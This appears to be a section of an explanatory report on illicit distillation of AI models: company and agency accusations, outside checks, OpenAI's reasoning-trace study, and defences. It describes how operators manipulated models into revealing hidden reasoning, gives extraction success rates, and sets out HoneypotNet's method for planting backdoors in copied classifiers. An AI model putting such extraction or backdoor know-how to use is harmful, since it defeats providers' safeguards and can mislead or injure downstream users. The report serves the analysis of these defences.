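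Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original safeguards. This prediction is reasonable, but Anthropic's disclosure contains no tests of such models. The best support comes from an experiment on a different kind of refusal. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open models on financial reasoning from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship when the subject was sensitive in China than when it was not. The students became better at finance but were no more censored than before. The study comes from a company that sells AI systems for finance, so independent replication would be useful.

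Copying can also weaken the student's existing safeguards, as happened when De Muri and colleagues distilled an untampered teacher on mathematics. But the copy's developer can add its own safety training and safeguards outside the model.

### What companies and agencies have reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

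| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It attributed the traffic "with high confidence" using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic reportedly moved to it within 24 hours.

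The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a rival model learned. DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the total, but it contained about 150 times as many examples as s1K, the small but effective transfer set described earlier. But some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have been ordinary work. MiniMax's developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check their own software, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

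The three US security agencies published that document, a joint advisory, in September 2026. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies and puts the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and they describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. R1 came out in early 2025, before several of the other models on the list, so those models could only have contributed to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems are a reason for caution about which model trained which, but they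 don't refute the general accusation.

In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in readable form, without breaking encryption or entering a database. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It also reports related activity across more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI had stopped by 28 July.

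Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that these were attempts and that OpenAI gave no success rate. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more for security reasons.

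By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

### What outsiders can confirm

Researchers from German institutes, the AI safety organisation MATS Research and the security company Snyk independently found the weakness that exposed hidden reasoning and demonstrated it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies have since blocked the method. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that the same team gave several open models 90 questions, along with the first few words of a commercial model's hidden reasoning. For some prompts, the continuations from Moonshot's Kimi K3 were strikingly similar to those from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American open model showed no such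 similarity to Claude.

The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". For example, Kimi might have learned the style from these models' outputs that other people had posted online.

It is much harder for outsiders to check who sent the requests and what happened to the replies. A provider can see the requests in its own logs, but the logs do not show whether anyone trained a model on the replies. Anthropic has partial evidence about MiniMax because it matched the timing of the traffic to MiniMax's public product plans. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was produced by distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US accusations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral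 and widely used technique.

The ministry is right that the technique is common. Stanford researchers made Alpaca, the dataset used in many of the backdoor experiments above, by having an OpenAI model write the instructions and answers. Yu and colleagues' company openly trained its models on a Chinese rival's output. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source development and warned that restricting it would put the US at a disadvantage. But the accusations against the Chinese companies concern fraudulent accounts, breaches of the providers' terms and the scale of the copying, and the fact that distillation is common doesn't address them.

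### How much copying explains

Anthropic attributes the accused companies' rapid progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. It argues that the progress therefore doesn't show that US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China have failed. Anthropic has long supported those restrictions, so it has an interest in whether this explanation is accepted, as do the Chinese companies that deny it.

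Comparing the same model trained with and without the disputed data would settle the question, but nobody has published that comparison. Without it, evidence that a company collected a lot of output doesn't show how much that output improved its model. In Yu and colleagues' results, for example, a model trained on its own answers reached the same finance score as one taught by the stronger Chinese model. Anyone who saw only the second model's improvement might have credited all of it to the teacher.

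That result concerns one narrow subject and doesn't rule out large gains in others. DeepSeek's own small student models improved a great deal when trained on R1's written reasoning. But DeepSeek had access to R1's full reasoning, while a company copying Claude or GPT normally gets only answers and summaries of the reasoning.

### OpenAI's study of reasoning traces

OpenAI tested how much difference the hidden reasoning makes. It trained two students from the same starting model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student's training data contained what a customer sees: the final replies, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. The other student's data also included the teacher's exact reasoning.

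OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* and Asianet Newsable describe the results, but neither gives figures for the size of the difference. After sequence distillation, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the student trained on summaries. After both students also went through some reinforcement learning, the student trained on the exact reasoning was ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested for its answers. With less computation, the student trained on summaries did better.

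OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results support a fairly modest version of this claim. Training on the hidden reasoning gave the student an early advantage, but further training removed or reversed it at the lower computation levels. An attacker who can use a lot of computation might still benefit from the reasoning. The comparison measures only what exact reasoning adds to summaries and answers, not how much dangerous skill a student learns from the answers alone, which the provider cannot hide.

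### Defences and their costs

A provider can look for suspicious patterns in its traffic. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods and matching timing are other warning signs.

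Copiers can spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. In OpenAI's July campaign, the average over the two busiest days was about four requests per user. No single account would have stood out, so the provider has to compare many customers' activity. This requires keeping records of what people ask, which Wang and colleagues criticise as a privacy risk. Anthropic has also tightened its identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which makes access harder for honest users in those groups.

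Hiding the reasoning more thoroughly is another option. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, and people may find methods that its automated attackers did not.

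Hiding reasoning traces to block distillation also hurts customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to see what went wrong when a model works unsupervised. The reasoning often gives the first sign that the model has stopped following instructions, so a customer who sees only a summary may notice later, perhaps after the model has deleted something.

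A third approach is to alter the replies so that they make poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this by changing how the model picks each token. In simplified form, the chance of picking token i is proportional to

pᵢ · exp(λdᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the model's ordinary probability for the token, dᵢ is an estimate of how much training on it would harm a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and only the second is harmful to a student, with d = 1. Setting λ = 0 leaves these probabilities unchanged, while λ = 1 raises the second word's probability to 64%. Honest customers then get worse answers more often, but only if the second word leads to a worse answer than the first.

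To limit this harm, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering replies only for suspected copiers. A customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would then get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also warn that the accused companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

Copiers can also adapt by giving more weight to the most useful examples. *The Distillation Game* tested students that do this, and on two sets of mathematics problems they recovered substantially more ability than standard tests of the defences had suggested. Defensive distillation failed in a similar way. Against these students, a defence that needs little computation did nearly as well as ones that need much more, but the paper concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

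Watermarks are meant to detect copying, not prevent it. The owner puts a subtle pattern in the model's replies, and a model trained on them may learn the pattern, which the owner can later look for. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a way to rewrite the model's reasoning to add such a pattern while keeping the answers correct, and reports reliable detection with no false alarms. False alarms matter especially here because each one would mean accusing an innocent company. A watermark helps only if the owner can test the suspected copy, and it may not survive if the copier rewrites the text before training.

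### HoneypotNet: a backdoor for the copier

HoneypotNet goes further than a watermark by planting a backdoor in copies trained on the teacher's outputs without permission. The copies inherit the backdoor as students do in the attacks described in earlier sections, but here the teacher's rightful owner plants it.

The method protects image classifiers. Wang and colleagues assume that the owner can't tell a copier's queries from a customer's and can't change the images people send. The owner can change only the probabilities that the classifier returns. The original model stays as it is except for its last layer, which the owner replaces with a new "honeypot" layer. Training this layer takes 30 rounds of three steps:

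1. The owner imitates a copier by training a small stand-in network on the honeypot layer's answers to a set of ordinary photographs.
2. The owner searches for a small square of pixels, the trigger, that makes the stand-in network choose a particular class whatever else is in the picture.
3. The owner adjusts the honeypot layer so that it still agrees with the original model on ordinary photographs but chooses the target class when the trigger is present.

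The third step minimises the average of

H(f(x), h(x)) + H(y, h(x′))

where H is the cross-entropy, f(x) is the original model's answer for a photograph x, h is the honeypot layer's answer, x′ is the photograph with the trigger added, and y is the target class. The first term protects the service's ordinary answers, and the second plants the backdoor.

The copier never sees the trigger, so the backdoor has to reach the copy through the probabilities for ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues argue that the trigger exploits the same kind of weakness as a universal adversarial perturbation, and that the altered probabilities lead the copy to develop this weakness too. The owner can use the stand-in network to search for a trigger and a set of probabilities that work together.

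The owner in these experiments didn't know which images the copier would use. The stand-in network trained on 5,000 pictures from one collection, while the copier sent 30,000 from another, ImageNet. The table shows the results for KnockoffNets. For the two CIFAR datasets the trigger was 6 pixels wide, and for the others 28:

| Dataset | Original model's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, HoneypotNet | Copy's ASR, HoneypotNet |
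|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 83.0% | 82.3% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.6% | 52.7% | 50.6% | 85.7% |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 78.4% | 61.3% | 60.0% | 78.3% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 77.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% | 79.1% |

The copies were only slightly less accurate than copies of an undefended model, so a copier would probably not notice anything wrong. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 57.0% to 92.4% across five copying methods. One method used only the classifier's top answer, and its copies still had an ASR of at least 78.6%, so returning labels without probabilities doesn't prevent the backdoor from passing to the copy. These copies were much less accurate, though, at 30.5% on birds.

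The backdoor also reached copies with a different architecture from the original. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 51.7% to 97.2%, with both extremes on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues then tested two defenses a copier might use. A detection method could not distinguish triggered images from clean ones, and a method that removes suspicious neurons left the ASR high even with 1,000 clean images. They did not test adversarial training, the more obvious defense against this kind of trigger.

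The owner can use the backdoor to check a suspected copy by sending it pictures with the trigger. Wang and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of copying if the suspected model puts more than about 10% of these pictures in the target class. KnockoffNets copies of an undefended model had an ASR below 1% on CIFAR-100, birds and objects. The paper doesn't say which trigger these copies received, and it reports no test on models that other developers trained independently. That test is essential because the trigger might also work on clean models, as ADBA's did on CIFAR-10. The owner could then accuse a competitor that had copied nothing.

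A larger trigger makes the problem worse. When Wang and colleagues widened the trigger beyond 6 pixels on CIFAR-10, its success against the original model rose abruptly, even though that model had no honeypot layer.

The protected service has the backdoor as well, because the second term of the loss trains the honeypot layer to respond to the trigger. Wang and colleagues say this adds no risk to the original model, which is true of the layers they leave unchanged, but customers receive their answers from the honeypot layer. If the trigger leaked, or a copier worked it out by studying the copy, whoever had it could use it against the owner's customers. The effect on the service's accuracy in ordinary use is also uncertain, because the main results give the accuracy of the copies and not of the protected service.

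Wang and colleagues also suggest, as a deterrent, using the trigger to disrupt a confirmed copy by making it give the target answer for any picture that carries the trigger. The wrong answers could reach customers who don't know where the copy came from, and could injure them if the copy reads medical scans or road signs.
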